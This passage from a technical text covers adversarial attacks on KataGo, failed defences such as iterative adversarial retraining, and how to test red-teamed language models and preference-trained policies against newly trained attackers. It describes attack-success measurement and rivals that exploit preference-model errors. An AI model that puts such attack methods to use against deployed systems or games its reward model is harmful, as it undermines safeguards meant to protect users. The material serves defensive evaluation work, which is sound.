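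Training a new attacker against the patched KataGo exposed a second weakness. This attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. KataGo typically predicts a win with more than 99 per cent confidence until shortly before the capture. More search helps KataGo only a little. The attacker won 97.3 per cent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 visits per move, which makes it much stronger than the best humans. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move, the attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games.

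The attacker loses to amateurs, so it beats KataGo by exploiting a specific fault rather than by playing better Go. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the attacker's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 per cent of the time without computer help.

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the old attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. After another 1,155 GPU-days of training, the attacker won 47 per cent of 400 games at 4,096 visits, again by capturing a ring. A tester who used only the old attacker could therefore have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

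Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, followed KataGo's retraining for another year and tested two more defences. One was nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender trained in turn. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through local patterns, with a vision transformer. The last column gives the attacker's training compute as a share of the defender's:

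| Defender | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023, retrained | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023, retrained | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023, different attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024, retrained | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024, retrained | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
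| Nine rounds, new attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The figure in the first row differs from the 14 per cent that Wang and colleagues give for the same attacker because the later paper uses a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute.

The nine-round experiment most closely resembles the attacker–defender training of language models. Each defender played 18 per cent of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and its training data included games from every earlier round. The final defender lost 81 per cent of games at 512 visits to a new attacker, which started from an early version of the original attacker and had not trained against the intermediate defenders. Yet the final defender had beaten all the earlier attackers, and both sides had seemed to improve steadily when every attacker was compared against every defender.

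The defence gave some protection when the defender searched more. The same new attacker won only 4 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, and further training stopped improving its results. A second new attacker, trained from a different starting point, also failed against deeper search. But the last attacker in the series, with about five times as much training compute as the first new one, won 59 per cent at 4,096 visits. The defence also weakened the program, which lost 66 per cent of its games against the original KataGo.

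Some intermediate defenders looked much more robust than they were. The attackers trained against the fifth, sixth and eighth defenders won relatively few games, but the final attacker beat all three. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers had settled on poor strategies.

The transformer result is harder to interpret, because the network had only 563 GPU-days of training, while the attacker had 2,632, most of them from earlier work. It does show that the weakness is not limited to convolutional networks. Even the original attacker, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5 per cent of games at 512 visits. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* describes a network that combines the two designs, and Tseng and colleagues report that this hybrid is more robust but still vulnerable.

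None of these defences used PSRO or league training. Both groups of researchers describe such methods as promising alternatives, so their results are evidence against ordinary self-play and repeated retraining, but not against every method that seeks an equilibrium.

The percentages also don't carry over to language models. The Go attackers could query a copy of KataGo's network without limit, while someone attacking a hosted chatbot may have few queries before the provider blocks the account. A chatbot can also refuse a suspicious request, and Go has no equally safe move. In other ways Go is the easier case, because the rules decide who won, the attacker can choose only among legal moves, and the game is exactly zero-sum. In both settings, though, success against old attackers, even nine generations of them, is poor evidence of success against the next one.

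### How to test a defender

A sound test of a red-teamed language model has seven steps:

1. Freeze the defender, including its instructions and any filters.
2. Train new attackers against it from several starting points.
3. Set limits on training compute, queries and attempts per request beforehand, and publish them.
4. Plot the attack success rate against the budget.
5. Score the answers with a judge that neither player trained on, and have people check a sample.
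6. Add attackers that other methods produced.
7. Measure how often the defender refuses harmless requests.

The second step guards against attackers that settle on a poor strategy, as several did in Go. An attacker's strength also depends on its training settings, and the best settings can differ between defences. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) reports a test of six defences for reinforcement learning agents, each against 432 attackers that differed only in their training settings. The strongest 5 per cent of attackers against one defence overlapped little with the strongest against another. Reusing the settings that worked against an earlier model can therefore make a new one look safer than it is.

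An attacker's success rate means little unless the compute used to train the attacker is also reported. Tseng and colleagues propose measuring robustness by the smallest amount of compute needed to train an attacker that wins at a chosen rate. Any attack that reaches that rate gives an upper bound on this amount, since another attack might need less compute. Plotting success rate against training compute is more informative than reporting a single point because it shows whether the attacker was still improving when the budget ran out.

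Measured exploitability also depends on how the attacker uses its queries. Wallace and colleagues had the same attacker model, with fixed weights, either make separate attempts against a GPT-5-series defender or revise one attack after seeing how the defender responded. Revising succeeded more often for the same number of queries, especially when that number was large. A test that allows only separate attempts would therefore understate the defender's exploitability.

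Suppose an attacker makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If its true success rate were 1 per cent, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. The tester can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that this attacker's success rate is below about 1 per cent. With 3,000 failures and no successes, the limit would fall to about 0.1 per cent.

This calculation does not limit a different attacker's win rate. By the same formula, the old attacker's 50 losses to retrained KataGo put its win rate below 5.8 per cent at that level of search. That limit was valid for the old attacker, but it could not be used to predict how the attacker would perform after more training.

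The limit applies only to a single attempt, even for the same attacker. The attempts must also be a fair sample of what the attacker does. Ten attempts on each of 30 requests provide less information than one attempt on each of 300, because a defender that resists one attack on a request will probably resist similar attacks on that request.

Judge errors also change the result. If the judge misses half of all harmful answers, 300 attempts without a recorded success show only that the true success rate is below 2 per cent. If it wrongly flags 1 per cent of safe answers, a perfect defender would appear to fail about three times in 300 attempts.

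The last step is necessary because a defender that refuses every request would pass all the other steps. Over-refusal corresponds to the loss of playing strength in Go.

### What the published tests include

Nasr and colleagues reported in 2025 that adaptive attackers defeated most of the published defences they tested. This is a good reason to distrust results based only on stored attacks, and some newer work goes beyond such tests.

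Paulus and colleagues tested AdvGame's frozen defender with established attack methods, which adapt a prompt to the target but treat each request separately. An attacker trained on thousands of requests could learn to exploit a weakness in the defender that applies to all of them. AdvGame's own attacker was trained this way, but the defender trained alongside it and learned to resist it.

In the cross-play by La Malfa and colleagues, neither attacker had trained against the defender it faced. OpenAI's GPT-Red finished training before GPT-5.6 learned from GPT-Red's attacks. In both cases, the missing experiment is to train a new attacker's weights against the finished defender.

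The exploitability curve in the Red Teaming Game by Ma and colleagues uses newly trained opponents, but they are all trained by the same procedure as the population. The curve would therefore miss any weakness that this procedure consistently fails to find.

### How to test a preference-trained model

The equivalent test for preference training is simpler, because the preference model supplies the payoff. The tester freezes the finished policy, trains a rival to beat it under the same preference model, and subtracts one half from the rival's win rate on new prompts. If the rival wins 58 per cent of 2,000 comparisons, the policy's exploitability is at least about 0.08, with a standard error of 0.011. The tester should use a separate set of prompts to choose the best version of the rival, or the estimate will be too high.

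The rival can start as a copy of the frozen policy. Because the copy ties with the original, it has a useful training signal from the beginning, unlike the chess opponent that never won. But a copy may explore only answers like the ones it already gives, so some rivals should start elsewhere, for example from the reference policy. Reporting each rival's KL divergence from the reference policy would show whether it wins with ordinary answers or only with very unusual ones.

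Another check takes less compute because it needs no training. The rival draws several answers from the frozen policy and gives the one that the preference model rates best against the others. If the policy were an exact equilibrium of the unpenalised game, whichever answer the rival chose would win at most half the time against a new answer from the policy. At the other extreme, if the preference model ranked all answers in a strict order and always preferred the higher one, the best of four answers would beat a fifth 80 per cent of the time, because the fifth would be the best of all five only one time in five. The policy's exploitability would then be at least 0.30.

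At an exact PairRM equilibrium, every answer the policy gives would tie with the policy, so PairRM would have little basis for choosing among them. SPPO's final model would probably fail this check, since choosing among its answers with PairRM still raised its AlpacaEval score. But GPT-4-Turbo scored AlpacaEval, so the gain doesn't directly measure exploitability under PairRM.

Tiapkin and colleagues tracked exploitability during training in synthetic games, but the preference experiments on language models described earlier report win rates against the starting model, models trained with other methods, or a benchmark's stored answers. None of these opponents was trained against the finished policy, so a high win rate over them doesn't show that the policy is close to equilibrium.

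The summarisation study by Munos and colleagues comes closest to training a rival against a finished policy, but its rival was trained to beat the frozen starting model. Under PaLM 2's preferences, the rival's win rate puts the starting model's exploitability at 0.44 or more. The RLHF baseline, which was not trained against any opponent, had a higher win rate that raises this bound to at least 0.49. The rival was trained with a different preference model and a KL penalty, so it may have done better by its own objective. Still, a tester who relied on the rival alone would have underestimated how easy the starting model was to beat.

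A complete test would also have people compare the rival's winning answers with the frozen policy's. If they prefer the rival's, the rival has found better answers that the policy failed to learn. If they prefer the frozen policy's, the rival has found an error in the preference model, and training the policy to match the rival would make its answers worse.
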